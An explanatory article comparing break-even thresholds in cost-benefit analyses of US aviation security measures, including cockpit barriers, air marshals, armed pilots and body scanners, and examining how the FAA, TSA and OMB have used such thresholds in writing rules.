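For armed pilots, they start from an estimate that air marshals are on about 5 percent of flights and armed pilots on five times as many. They assume that an armed pilot, when present, stops nearly every hijacking that reaches the cockpit, so the programme stops 25 percent of them. This lowers the hijackers' success rate by 1.7 percentage points, which they round to 2. The programme breaks even if the chance of an attack is about 2 percent a year, or one attack every 50 years.

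Stewart and Mueller also assume that air marshals almost always stop a hijacking when they are aboard. They double the marshals' coverage to 10 percent of flights, in case the service picks the riskier ones. The marshals cost $950 million in budget and about $250 million in fares that airlines lose on the free seats. If marshals reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, they break even at 2.4 attacks a year.

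Rounding lowers the marshals' threshold here. Ten percent of 6.6 is 0.66 of a point, which gives a threshold of 3.6 attacks a year. The table gives the unrounded results and restates each threshold on the other baseline because, as explained earlier, the article's thresholds make sense only as rates of attempts.

| Measure | Cost per year | Risk reduction, in points | Threshold in attempts | Threshold in attacks that would beat all the other layers |
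|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5.0 | One every 184 years | One every 2,800 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 1.7 | One every 38 years | One every 570 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 0.66 | 3.6 a year | One every 4 years |
| Proposed mix | $357.5 million | 5.8 | One every 8 years | One every 120 years |

Marshals break even if one hijacking every four years would get past every other layer of security. This is the same requirement as 3.6 attempts a year, but it is easier to check. If marshals stop one in ten of the hijackings that would get past the other layers, the other nine succeed. At the break-even rate, the United States should have suffered five or six successful hijackings in the 25 years since 9/11, but it has had none. This check does not depend on how good the other layers are, although it ignores any hijackers whom the marshals deterred.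 It is weaker if marshals are on a quarter of the flights that hijackers choose, because the break-even rate would then imply only about two successes.

People still try to get into cockpits. In May 2026, a passenger on a Frontier Airlines flight from Puerto Rico to Chicago tried to open an exit and then force his way into the cockpit (Skores, *What an airline passenger encounters when they try to storm a cockpit*, 2026). Such an incident counts towards these thresholds only if it could have ended with the aircraft hitting a building.

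### The proposed mix

Stewart and Mueller suggest fitting barriers to the whole fleet, doubling the armed pilots' budget to $44 million and cutting the marshals' funding by three quarters, to $300 million. On their own inputs, 0.8 hijacking attempts in 100 would succeed under this mix, compared with 4.5 under the marshals and armed pilots already in service, and the change would save about $865 million a year. Their statement that the consequences for security would be negligible at most therefore understates the benefit.

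Most of the mix's cost still comes from its least useful part, the remaining marshals. Without them, the barriers and the larger force of armed pilots would cost $57.5 million, let through 0.83 attempts in 100 and break even at one attempt every 50 years. The marshals add $300 million to the cost and reduce the attempts let through to 0.81 in 100. That addition would break even only at about 29 attempts a year.

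The reason for keeping 500 to 1,000 marshals is that the government could put them on particular flights after a credible warning. The model omits this benefit because it assumes marshals are equally likely to be on any hijacked flight. Its value depends on how often such warnings come. Stewart and Mueller cite the Australian programme, which found little intelligence about which flights were at risk.

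### How far the inputs would have to move

The article also uses other inputs, including a checkpoint that stops half of all attempts, passengers and crew who stop nobody, and cockpit doors that work half as well. The barriers' threshold then ranges from one attack every 22 years, with a loss of $10 billion, to less than one every thousand years, with a loss of $200 billion. The armed pilots' threshold ranges from one attack every four and a half years to one every 360 years.

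The marshals break even at one attack every three years in the best case and at 12 a year in the worst case printed. Stewart and Mueller also include a row for them that shows a risk reduction of zero and dashes instead of thresholds, but the zero is again due to rounding. The unrounded low estimate is 0.3 of a percentage point, which puts the threshold at seven or eight attempts a year for a $50 billion loss.

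The marshals are harder to justify in their best case than the armed pilots are in their worst, mostly because a marshal costs about $3,300 per flight and an armed pilot about $15.

The least certain input is the barrier's 75 percent, which reuses the figure for the door. There is some evidence that a barrier would help. In RTCA trials with trained attackers and defenders, crew members who blocked the way without any equipment did not do well enough. A barrier also has to hold only until someone shuts the cockpit door. But the case for barriers does not depend on a figure as high as 75 percent. If they stopped just 10 percent of the hijackings that reached them, no more than the marshals do, they would break even at one attempt every 25 years.

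### Hardened cockpit doors

Stewart and Mueller first compared aviation measures in 2008 and found that hardened cockpit doors were very cost-effective and air marshals were not. They used the cost per life saved and left out damage to buildings and the economy. *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, their 2008 report on all such spending, fails any measure that costs more than $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

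The 2013 article assumes the doors are already in place and gives no break-even threshold for them, but its figures are enough to calculate one. The doors cost airlines $30 million to $50 million a year over ten years, including the extra fuel to carry them. They would reduce the share of attempts that succeed from 26.6% to 6.6%. That 20-point reduction would justify the cost if there were one attempt every 200 to 330 years, which makes the doors as cost-effective as the barriers or slightly more so.

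This counts only the doors' benefits. Stewart and Mueller point out that a hijacker who gets into the cockpit can use the door to keep everyone else out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

### Do the layers work independently?

Multiplying the layers together assumes that they work independently, which may not always hold. Stewart and Mueller suggest, for example, that some passengers might hang back if they think a marshal is aboard. They are more confident about independence in a later article, *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018), where they remark that a marshal's presence on the flight makes no difference to sniffer dogs. They add that doubling or halving the rates for individual layers has little effect on the total.

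That answers the worry that layers interfere with one another, but it does less to address differences in skill among hijackers. Each of the 11 pre-boarding layers might catch the same clumsy amateurs while a competent team gets past all of them. At the extreme, all 11 stop the same 10 percent of attempts, so 90 percent get aboard instead of 31 percent, and 19 in 100 succeed. Any new measure then has nearly three times as many attempts left to stop. The barriers' threshold drops to one attempt every 530 years, and the marshals' drops to 1.3 attempts a year, which is still very hard to believe.

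The barrier and the door depend on each other more directly, because the crew close the barrier only before opening the door. Stewart and Mueller set the door's figure at only 75 percent partly because it is sometimes open. If hijackers who get past the door always do so when it is open, the barrier is closed for all of them and the multiplication is right. If half of them force a locked door instead, the barrier is not closed for that half, so its risk reduction halves to 2.5 points and its threshold doubles to one attempt every 92 years.

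### The regulator's own threshold

Pilots' unions had wanted barriers for years. Some airlines fitted them from 2004 but later removed most of them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says it does not know why. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to require barriers on every new airliner delivered to a US passenger airline. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS 2024), the provision is named after Victor Saracini, the pilot whose aircraft the hijackers flew into the South Tower of the World Trade Center.

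The FAA issued the rule in June 2023 and included a break-even analysis in its Federal Register notice (2023). It estimated the loss from a single hijacking at $35.7 billion, half of what 9/11 cost New York City in deaths, buildings and short-term earnings. Dividing the rule's cost of $236.5 million by that loss gives 0.66 percent, which the FAA calls the annual probability of an attempted attack at which the rule breaks even. This is equivalent to about one attempt every 150 years.

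But the $236.5 million is the present value of about 50 years of costs. The cost per year is $20.3 million, and dividing that by $35.7 billion gives 0.057 percent, or one attack every 1,760 years. Stewart and Mueller wrote a briefing note in 2019, and one of them pointed out this error in a public comment on the draft rule. The FAA rejected the correction, replying that 0.66 percent does mean one attack every 151 years and that the commenter had himself called barriers cost-effective at one every 150. Both statements are true, but they don't show that the calculation was right, because a measure that breaks even at one attack every 1,760 years is also cost-effective at one every 150.

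The FAA also assumed that the rule would stop every attack, so its threshold is a number of attacks averted rather than attempted. With the layered model's risk reduction of 5 points, the corrected threshold is 1.1 percent, or one attempt every 88 years. The first mistake makes the threshold about 12 times too high and the second makes it about 20 times too low, so the published figure happens to be within a factor of two of the right one.

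The Federal Register notice does not endorse the briefing note, on the grounds that nobody can estimate the layers accurately. For example, the note puts the checkpoint search at 15 percent, while other researchers put it at 50. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to the result. Even with the checkpoint at 50 percent, the barriers in the 2013 article break even at about one attempt a century. The assumption that a barrier never fails is also an estimate, and it is less plausible than the estimates for the layers.

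None of this could have decided whether there would be a rule, because Congress had already ordered one.

### What happened to the barriers and the marshals

The rule was due to cover aircraft built after 25 August 2025. That spring the airlines' trade group asked for a delay because the FAA had not approved any barrier or the accompanying manuals and training, according to Reuters' *US airlines want FAA to delay secondary flight deck barrier requirement* (2025). AirlineGeeks' *FAA Grants Delay for Secondary Flight Deck Barrier Rule* reports that the FAA granted one year of the two the group had requested. Southwest went ahead despite the delay, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, 2025) called it the first major airline to begin using barriers under the 2018 mandate.

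The exemption ended on 25 August 2026, as Kirby reported in *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits* (2026). New barriers must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, according to Airways Magazine's *ALPA Urges FAA to Require Secondary Flight Deck Barriers on Existing Aircraft*. Regional airlines had asked for an exemption for the Embraer 170 and 175, but the FAA refused it in July, according to Jetsetter Guide's *Pilots Urge FAA to Mandate Cockpit Barrier Retrofits*.

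Aircraft already in service are not required to have a barrier. About 300 new passenger aircraft arrive each year, and CRS calculates that at that rate it would take roughly 28 years for most of the fleet to have one. A 2024 law requires the FAA to write a second rule for existing aircraft, on a timetable of about four and a half years. An advisory committee delivered its recommendations in September 2025, but the FAA had not yet required any retrofits when the first rule took effect in August 2026.

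The retrofit is closer to what Stewart and Mueller tested, since their $13.5 million a year covers barriers on every aircraft at once. The current price is about the same, as CRS estimates $207 million for 5,900 airliners, or $14 million a year over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate. Retrofits may cost more than factory installation, and the cost for older aircraft is spread over fewer remaining years. But even at double the price, the barriers would break even at about one attempt a century.

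The cut to the air marshals that the 2013 article proposed has not happened. There were 33 marshals on 9/11 and between 2,500 and 4,000 a decade later. *From Hijacking to COVID-19*, a history of the service by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives its later size only as "thousands". The service cost $1,055 million in fiscal 2016, when Stewart and Mueller tested it again, this time against bombers, and it failed again. They assumed that marshals were on 20 percent of flights and had a 5 percent chance of preventing the explosion, so the service would stop one in a hundred of the bombings that got that far.

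An official who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can still prefer to keep the marshals. Stewart and Mueller summarise earlier work in which they modelled a very risk-averse decision-maker who thinks the chance of an attack is only 1 percent a year. They found a 48 percent likelihood that this person would keep the service, but they say few government agencies, if any, are so cautious about other risks.

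## Why did academics and the government get different thresholds for airport body scanners?

Air marshals can do little about a bomber, so TSA relies on other measures, including body scanners at checkpoints. The scanner bounces millimetre waves off a passenger to detect plastic and liquid explosives that a metal detector misses. TSA began using scanners in 2008 and sped up their rollout after Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, the underwear bomber, failed to bring down an airliner on Christmas Day 2009.

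The two published break-even analyses of the scanners reach different thresholds because they count different things. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, found that the scanners repay their cost only if there is more than one attack every two years. TSA (2016) put the threshold at one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the aircraft. When both analyses count the same thing, TSA's threshold is mostly harder to meet. TSA also had a study from before 2016, which stayed secret until 2024.

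### The academic threshold

TSA had estimated that its first 1,000 scanners would cost about $650 million a year, including the staff to run them. It planned to have 1,800 by 2014, so Stewart and Mueller scaled the estimate to $1.2 billion a year.

Their lowest loss per attack is $2 billion, roughly the value of 300 lives at $6.5 million each. Their highest is $50 billion, based on a low estimate of 9/11's damage to the US economy. The midpoint of $26 billion favors the scanners, since an earlier RAND study estimated that shooting down an airliner with a missile would cause a loss of a little over $15 billion, even if US airspace closed for a week.

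For the risk reduction they use a layered model like the one for hijacking. Ten layers could stop the bomber before he boards, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. Passengers and crew then have a 50 percent chance of stopping him. The bomb has a 75 percent chance of going off, and if it does, the aircraft has a 75 percent chance of crashing. The share of attempts that bring down an airliner is:

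**0.9¹⁰ × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.098**

The scanner gets three chances to improve on this. It may catch the bomber, it may push him into using a less reliable detonator, or it may push him into carrying a bomb too small to destroy the aircraft. Stewart and Mueller give each of these a 50 percent chance, so only one in eight of the remaining attacks gets past all three. Successes fall from 9.8 to 1.2 per 100 attempts, a risk reduction of 8.6 percentage points. They treat this figure as uncertain, give it a range of 5 to 10 points and use the midpoint:

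**$1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 0.075) = 0.615 attacks a year**

That is about one every 20 months. This counts only bombers who board at a US airport, so it excludes Abdulmutallab and Richard Reid, the 2001 shoe bomber, who both boarded abroad.

Multiplying the three chances treats them as independent, which they are not. A bomber who has found a way to get a particular bomb past the scanner has probably also solved the problems of the detonator and the size of the charge. If the scanner has only a single 50 percent chance, the risk reduction is 4.9 points and the threshold rises to 0.94 attacks a year.

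### What does 90 percent confidence mean?

Stewart and Mueller also ran a Monte Carlo simulation. For a given attack rate, it repeatedly picks a loss and a risk reduction at random from their ranges and calculates whether the scanners would repay their cost. The share of runs with a net benefit is the probability that the scanners are worth having at that attack rate.

The answer depends on which values in each range are most likely, so they tried three distributions. In the first, both inputs follow a bell curve around the midpoint. In the second, every value in the range is equally likely. In the third, which is triangular, small losses and large risk reductions are the most likely.

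| Distribution of the inputs | Attacks a year for a 10 percent chance of net benefit | For a 50 percent chance | For a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| All values equally likely | 0.34 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| Triangular | 0.41 | 0.91 | 3.3 |

The last column is so much higher because the scanners have to pay for themselves even when the loss is small. If every loss between $2 billion and $50 billion is equally likely, one run in ten has a loss below $6.8 billion. At that loss and a risk reduction of 7.5 points, the scanners save $510 million per attempt, so it takes 2.4 attempts a year to cover $1.2 billion. The simulated figure is slightly higher because the risk reduction varies too.

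Stewart and Mueller suggest that a decision-maker may want 90 percent confidence before spending billions of dollars. But that standard guards only against wasting money. An official who worries more about a bomb than about waste could just as reasonably use the 10 percent column and buy the scanners if there is one attack every two or three years. If governments should go by average values, as Stewart and Mueller argue, the threshold to use is 0.615.

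The simulation also applies a single loss to every attack in a run. Some of the spread between $2 billion and $50 billion reflects uncertainty about the average loss. The rest reflects differences between attacks, since losing a half-empty aircraft costs less than losing a full one. These differences would even out over many attacks, so including them makes the 90 percent thresholds too high.

The thresholds stay fairly high when the inputs change. If the largest possible loss is $100 billion, there must be between 0.9 and 2.1 attacks a year for 90 percent confidence that the scanners are cost-effective. If the scanners can reduce risk by as much as 20 percentage points, the range is 1.2 to 1.9 attacks a year.

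### The court order and the comments

TSA had not planned to publish a cost-benefit analysis. It made scanners a routine part of screening without first asking for public comment, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington ordered TSA to follow the normal rulemaking process, which includes a regulatory impact analysis and a comment period.

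The proposed rule, published in March 2013, included a cost estimate but no break-even analysis. TSA wrote that it had done a risk-reduction analysis and that the results were classified. It disclosed only that the chance of a successful attack "generally decreases" as it deploys scanners.

Mueller and Stewart responded with Jim Harper, a privacy specialist at the Cato Institute, in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper et al., 2013). They pointed out that one extra bomb-sniffing dog at one airport would also reduce the chance of a successful attack. They saw no need for secrecy either, because an analyst can assume that the scanners work perfectly and publish whether they would then be worth the cost, without revealing the scanners' weaknesses to terrorists.

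The academics also objected to TSA's computer model of attacks on aviation. RAND, which reviewed the model at TSA's request, found that it had thousands of inputs, many of which nobody could estimate with much precision, and that its results could be "completely wrong". The model also dealt only with relative risk, so it could estimate how much a measure lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but not how likely an attack is.

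Harper and colleagues gave a new threshold for the scanners of 22 percent a year, or about one attack every five years. This is lower than the 2011 result by nearly a factor of three, though they called the difference slight and attributed it to a changed definition of a successful attack. The scanners must do as much good as before to repay their cost, but the new threshold counts only bombers who reach the checkpoint undetected, while the old one counts everyone who sets out to bomb an aircraft. Without scanners, a quarter of the bombers who reach the checkpoint undetected would succeed, compared with a tenth of all who set out.

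Other commenters quoted the 2011 threshold of one attack every two years, sometimes inaccurately. According to TSA, one cited an analysis as finding that scanners would have to prevent two or three attacks comparable to 9/11 each year. If this was Stewart and Mueller's article, the commenter had applied the threshold for 90 percent confidence to an attack several times more costly than any in the simulation.

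One commenter asked TSA either to estimate how much the scanners reduce the chance of a successful attack or to publish a break-even analysis. TSA chose the break-even analysis and added it to the final rule in March 2016, five years after the court order and eight years after the first scanners.

### TSA's threshold

TSA divided the loss from one attack by the scanners' yearly cost of $204.57 million to get the number of years of scanning that one averted attack would pay for. The loss was $9.1 million for each person on board, plus the price of the aircraft and a small sum for the emergency response. TSA did this calculation for five aircraft, assuming an average number of passengers and no survivors.

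| Aircraft | People killed | Aircraft and emergency response | Total loss | Threshold in attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | About 480 | $429 million | $4.8 billion | One every 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | About 270 | $306 million | $2.8 billion | One every 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | About 150 | $94 million | $1.4 billion | One every 7 years |
| Airbus A320 | About 130 | $98 million | $1.3 billion | One every 6.4 years |
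| Boeing 737-700 | About 110 | $79 million | $1.1 billion | One every 5.25 years |

The two large aircraft mostly fly international routes. For the three aircraft that TSA picked to represent cross-country and other popular routes, the threshold is between five and seven years.

TSA left out wider economic harm, such as people avoiding air travel, because it lacked the information to estimate it. TSA says, surely correctly, that its analysis therefore understates the scanners' benefits. Stewart and Mueller's loss figure of $26 billion is 20 times TSA's figure for an A320, and nearly all of the difference is wider economic harm.

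The cost estimates also differ widely. TSA's final figure covers 793 scanners, fewer than half of the 1,800 it had once planned, at about $260,000 per scanner per year, compared with $670,000 in Stewart and Mueller's estimate. TSA's unit cost seems to be lower mainly because the final rule counted only the hours that screeners spend operating the scanners, which cut $99 million a year from its earlier estimate. The average also includes 2008 and 2009, when TSA had few scanners and spent little on them. The cost for 2015 to 2017 alone is $236 million a year, which would shorten every threshold in the table by about an eighth.

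Neither analysis includes any extra road deaths caused by people driving to avoid the scanners. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that the aviation security measures introduced after 9/11 cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because some people drive rather than go through the airport. TSA replied to commenters that the research behind such claims concerned other measures, such as the screening of all checked bags, and that it had seen no credible evidence that scanners discourage people from flying. If scanners caused even 22 extra road deaths a year, their cost would double at TSA's own value per life, and the thresholds would halve.

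TSA never says whether it thinks attacks happen often enough to meet the threshold. It lists four plots since 2001 that involved non-metallic explosives, but scanners at US airports could not have stopped at least three of them. Reid and Abdulmutallab boarded abroad, and the bombs in the 2010 plot were inside printer cartridges rather than on anyone's body.

Some commenters argued that the scanners had no demonstrable benefit, because nobody had carried out a successful attack from a US airport since 9/11, even before TSA had any scanners. TSA answered that the lack of successful attacks supports the conclusion that the scanners do have a benefit. That could be true of the years since 2008, but the scanners can't explain why there were also no successful attacks between 2001 and 2008, before TSA had them.

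The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked the same appeals court to review the final rule, and the court combined the case with one brought by EPIC. The institute's *Joint Appendix* (2016), a collection of documents for the judges, includes TSA's full impact analysis and the comments by Harper, Mueller and Stewart.

### The secret study

The remaining study is TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011). A government appeals panel declassified it in April 2024, with many passages blacked out. TSA compared three ways of screening passengers over 13 years: metal detectors alone ($6.7 billion), scanners ($8.8 billion to $11.2 billion), and metal detectors with pat-downs ($17.2 billion). TSA concluded that scanners were the most cost-effective, "assuming a body-bomb attack".

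The released text contains no estimate of how often such attacks occur. TSA's charts compare the damage that scanners would avoid with the scanners' lifetime cost, for one to 13 attempted attacks. This is most of a break-even analysis, but the released text does not address whether enough attempts are likely for the damage avoided to exceed the cost. TSA had a second model that measures how likely terrorists are to choose each type of attack, but the analysts mention using it only for the size of the losses. They also held the threat constant and left to an appendix the possibility that terrorists would switch to other kinds of attack.

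Even with an estimate of the attack rate, readers couldn't use this study to work out whether scanners are worth adding to metal detectors, because they would also need the extra cost of adding them. TSA gives only total costs, and it warns in a footnote that the metal detectors' total can't be subtracted from the scanners' because the two overlap.

If this is the classified analysis that TSA cited in 2013, Harper and colleagues guessed correctly. They suspected from TSA's one sentence on the subject that the agency had shown that scanners reduce risk, but had not shown that the reduction was large enough to justify the cost.

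On the study's most cautious forecast, which assumes that the technology never improves, full deployment reduces the success rate of unskilled attackers by 48 percent and that of skilled attackers by 21 percent. Both reductions are smaller than the 87.5 percent that TSA's critics, Stewart and Mueller, had assumed. Using TSA's percentages in their formula, with no other changes, raises the threshold from 0.6 attempts a year to 1.0 for unskilled attackers and 2.2 for skilled ones. TSA's other two forecasts assume that the scanners will improve, and so give a larger reduction.

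Coverage also matters, because TSA assumed that skilled attackers would look for a lane without a scanner. It gave scanners almost no credit for stopping them until every lane had a scanner or an equivalent. When a commenter made a similar point about the 2013 proposal, TSA replied that this was an "all or nothing" view and that it was sending scanners to the highest-risk airports first. That is a sensible way to use a limited number of machines, but it means the $205 million in the final rule buys less protection than the full deployment in the secret study.

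### Changing one input at a time

The table compares the two published thresholds by starting from Stewart and Mueller's figure and replacing their inputs with TSA's one at a time. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Stewart and Mueller's inputs: $1.2 billion a year, $26 billion per attack, 7.5 points | One every 1.6 years |
| TSA's cost of $205 million a year | One every 9.5 years |
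| Count only attacks that would beat all the other layers, of which scanners stop 87.5 percent | One every 111 years |
| Count only attacks that the scanners avert | One every 127 years |
| TSA's loss of $1.3 billion for an A320 | One every 6.4 years |

The change in what counts as an attack has a larger effect than the change in cost. It is the baseline problem again: Stewart and Mueller describe a rate of attempts as a rate of otherwise successful attacks. In their model the scanners stop 8.6 of the 9.8 attacks in every 100 that would otherwise succeed, which is 87.5 percent. If the cost stays at $1.2 billion and only the baseline changes, the threshold is:

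**$1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 0.875) = 0.053 attacks a year**

That is one every 19 years instead of one every 20 months.

TSA used a much smaller loss, which moves the threshold in the opposite direction and cancels most of the effect of the other changes. The published figures for an A320 therefore appear to differ by a factor of only about four, although the inputs differ by much more.

One can also convert TSA's thresholds to Stewart and Mueller's baseline. For an A320, $205 million divided by 7.5 percent of $1.3 billion gives 2.1 attempts a year, more than three times the academic threshold of 0.6. Across the five aircraft, the converted thresholds range from 0.57 to 2.5, and only the A380's is below the academic one. On the same baseline, the government's analysis made a weaker case for scanners than the article did, although the published figures of "one attack every 6.4 years" in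 the final rule and "more than one every two years" in the article suggest the opposite.

The best available inputs come from both studies. TSA's cost for 2015 to 2017 is better than an extrapolation from 2010, and its range of 21 to 48 percent comes from simulated attacks, whereas Stewart and Mueller chose their figure to be generous. With TSA's cost and percentages and a loss of $26 billion, the scanners break even if an attack would get past all the other layers once every 23 to 53 years. With a loss of $1.3 billion, they break even only if that would happen once every one to three years. The wider economic harm therefore affects the threshold more than anything else the two sides disagreed about. TSA left it out, while Stewart and Mueller used the midpoint of a very wide range.

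There is a little evidence on whether the easier of these thresholds is met. Harper and colleagues found only four people worldwide who boarded an aircraft with a bomb on their body in the nine years after 9/11, and none of them boarded in the United States. If a tenth of attempts would succeed without scanners, one success every 23 to 53 years implies between two and four attempts in nine years. Finding none is fairly good evidence against a rate of four and weak evidence against a rate of two. The count also leaves out any plot that police broke up before the bomber reached the airport, which would be an attempt under the layered model.

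## How do governments use break-even analysis when they write security rules?

A clean-air rule normally includes an estimate of its benefits in dollars, but most US security rules have included only a break-even threshold, or neither. This practice goes back to choices that White House officials made in the first years after 9/11. TSA published a threshold for body scanners only after it had lost a court case and a commenter had asked for one.

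### A softer test

By March 2003, OMB had counted 69 draft, proposed and final rules on homeland security. *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations* (Ellig, Guiora and McKenzie, 2006) reports that 49 of them aimed to make an attack less likely and six aimed to limit the damage from one. Private owners hold most of the country's critical infrastructure, so government budgets leave out much of the cost of such rules.

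In a February notice, OMB (2003) asked the public how to improve the analysis of security rules. In its report to Congress later that year, OMB discussed how hard it is to measure the benefits of preventing terrorism, but also worried about costs that nobody had valued in dollars, including lost time, privacy, civil liberties and economic productivity. These costs raise the break-even threshold just as dollar costs do. If the privacy that travellers lose is worth half as much as the money a rule costs, the true threshold is 50% higher than the published one.

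John Graham ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews draft rules, from 2001 to 2006. Near the end of his term, he told a gathering of former OIRA heads that "a more practical and 'soft' test" would apply to homeland security rules. The Center for Effective Government's *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security Policy*, which was hostile to the administration, took the quotation from a trade newsletter. Break-even analysis fits Graham's description, although he did not name a method in the remark as reported.

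Some rules did not get even a lenient test. CQ (2006) quotes Sally Katzen, who had held Graham's job under President Clinton, as saying the department had "issued any number of regs without going through cost-benefit analysis". Officials replied that the rules had to take effect quickly. Katzen complained that the same administration insisted on full analysis when a rule protected public health.

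OMB's yearly reports to Congress add up the costs and benefits of federal rules, but they left out nearly all of the department's rules. OMB explained that the benefits depend on how likely and how severe a hypothetical attack would be, and that "judgments are conjectural" on both. The Center for Progressive Reform's *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test, Obama Administration Confirms* quotes this passage and uses it to argue against cost-benefit analysis in general. If security rules are excused from the analysis because their benefits are conjectural, the centre argues, environmental rules should be excused too, since forecasts of climate damage are also conjectural.

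Uncertainty alone can't explain the difference in treatment. In 2003 OMB published a benefit estimate of $101 billion to $119 billion a year for four clean-air rules, even though it listed five key assumptions behind those figures. One was that fine particles cause early deaths at the concentrations most Americans breathe, and another was that every kind of fine particle is equally deadly.

But unlike security analysts, clean-air analysts can compare death rates among people who breathe different amounts of pollution, which at least tells them roughly how large the effect might be. The centre has shown that OMB was inconsistent about uncertainty, which is a weaker conclusion than the one it wanted.

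### Circular A-4, from 2003 to 2023 and back

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2003) told agencies that they "should carry out" a threshold analysis whenever the benefits or costs they could not quantify were likely to be important, which is nearly always the case for counterterrorism rules. The circular refined a 1996 guide to best practice and applied to proposed rules that agencies sent for review after the end of 2003.

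OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), revised in November of that year, recommended threshold analysis less strongly than the earlier version. Its general advice on benefits that agencies can't price said only that they "may also consider" such an analysis. But it put more emphasis on quantification, and asked agencies to reconsider whether they could now measure effects they couldn't measure a decade earlier. An agency that followed this advice would have tried to estimate how much a security rule reduces risk before resorting to a threshold analysis.

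Few agencies had the chance to apply the 2023 version of Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003. Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, dates the rescission to February. The 2003 text, which says agencies "should" use break-even analysis, has been in force since then.

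Graham, now a professor at Indiana University, thinks some of the Biden-era changes will return in a modified form. He and his former OIRA colleague Paul Noe argue this in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026).

The version also affects the arithmetic, because the 2003 circular uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 revision used 2 percent for most purposes. The rate matters when a rule requires a large initial purchase. For the cockpit barriers, which cost $200 million and last 20 years, the yearly cost is about $12 million at 2 percent and $19 million at 7 percent. With Stewart and Mueller's other inputs, the break-even threshold moves from one attempt every 200 years to one every 130. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about the loss from an attack, and it would be even smaller for a rule whose main cost is wages.

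The same executive order gave security rules another exemption. It requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they issue a new one, but its definition of a regulation excludes those that concern homeland security. The exemption covers only the order's requirements, so a major homeland security rule still needs a cost-benefit analysis under a 1993 order.

### Document checks at the land border

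The passport rule for land borders is the best example of a break-even threshold based on a full model of terrorism risk. The State Department and US Customs and Border Protection proposed the rule for people arriving from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere, and OMB wanted a cost-benefit analysis. RAND considered the available data and methods inadequate for one, so Tom LaTourrette and Henry Willis instead calculated how much the rule would have to reduce terrorism risk to break even. They published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2008.

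The expected yearly loss came from the insurers' model described earlier. An insurer that sells terrorism cover needs the average yearly loss to set a premium, and a regulator needs the same average to judge a rule. The model combines engineering estimates of the damage from each kind of attack with experts' judgements about how often terrorists would attempt it. The regulator's figure therefore still depends on a judgement about the attack rate, made by people who were thinking about insurance.

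At a value of $3 million per life, the model's expected loss is $2.7 billion a year, so the required risk reduction is:

**$360 million ÷ $2.7 billion = 13 percent**

To break even, the rule must reduce total expected losses from terrorism in the United States by 13 percent, or by 9 percent if each life is valued at $6 million.

Even the lowest risk that LaTourrette and Willis tried, half the model's estimate, may be too high. The Cato Institute's count for 1975 to 2025 averages about 70 deaths a year, less than a sixth of the model's average of 450. The last row of the table shows the result if deaths and property losses both fall in proportion to the historical average.

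| Level of terrorism risk | Expected loss per year | Risk reduction the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the model's estimate | $5.4 billion to $8.2 billion | 4 to 7 percent |
| The model's estimate | $2.7 billion to $4.1 billion | 9 to 13 percent |
| Half the model's estimate | $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion | 18 to 27 percent |
| Average for 1975 to 2025 | $420 million to $640 million | 56 to 86 percent |

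The rule fails on the historical average because it would have to remove more than half of all terrorism losses, which no document check at one kind of border crossing could plausibly do. It might pass on the model's estimate. Defenders of the model can fairly argue that 50 years is too short a period to include the worst attacks, such as a nuclear detonation, and that insurers don't rely on history alone for this reason. But the case for the rule then depends mainly on attacks that have never happened.

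The threshold is also calculated as if preventing terrorism were the rule's only benefit. Suppose that standard documents speed up inspections and save travellers and officers $160 million a year. An analyst should subtract that from the $360 million cost before dividing, which lowers the required reduction at $3 million per life from 13 to 7 percent. This step can matter a great deal for security rules, because their side benefits are often the only ones anybody can measure.

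### What the department's thresholds take for granted

Most of the department's thresholds have been simpler than this one. The ammonium nitrate figure, for example, assumes that the programme stops every repeat of the Oklahoma City bombing. Farrow and Shapiro criticised such hidden assumptions in 2009, but they accept that security involves "complex or poorly understood probabilities and consequences" and that moving to an explicit analysis of expected costs will be difficult.

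An analyst who uses a famous attack as the benchmark may be assuming, without saying so, that every averted attack would have been as damaging. Suppose a rule on explosives costs $50 million a year and the analyst uses a past bombing that did $1 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if it averts one such bombing every 20 years. If only one bombing in ten would be that bad and the rest would do $100 million of damage each, the average loss is $190 million and the rule has to avert one bombing about every four years. Officials who hear "one Oklahoma City every so many years" are unlikely to make that conversion themselves.

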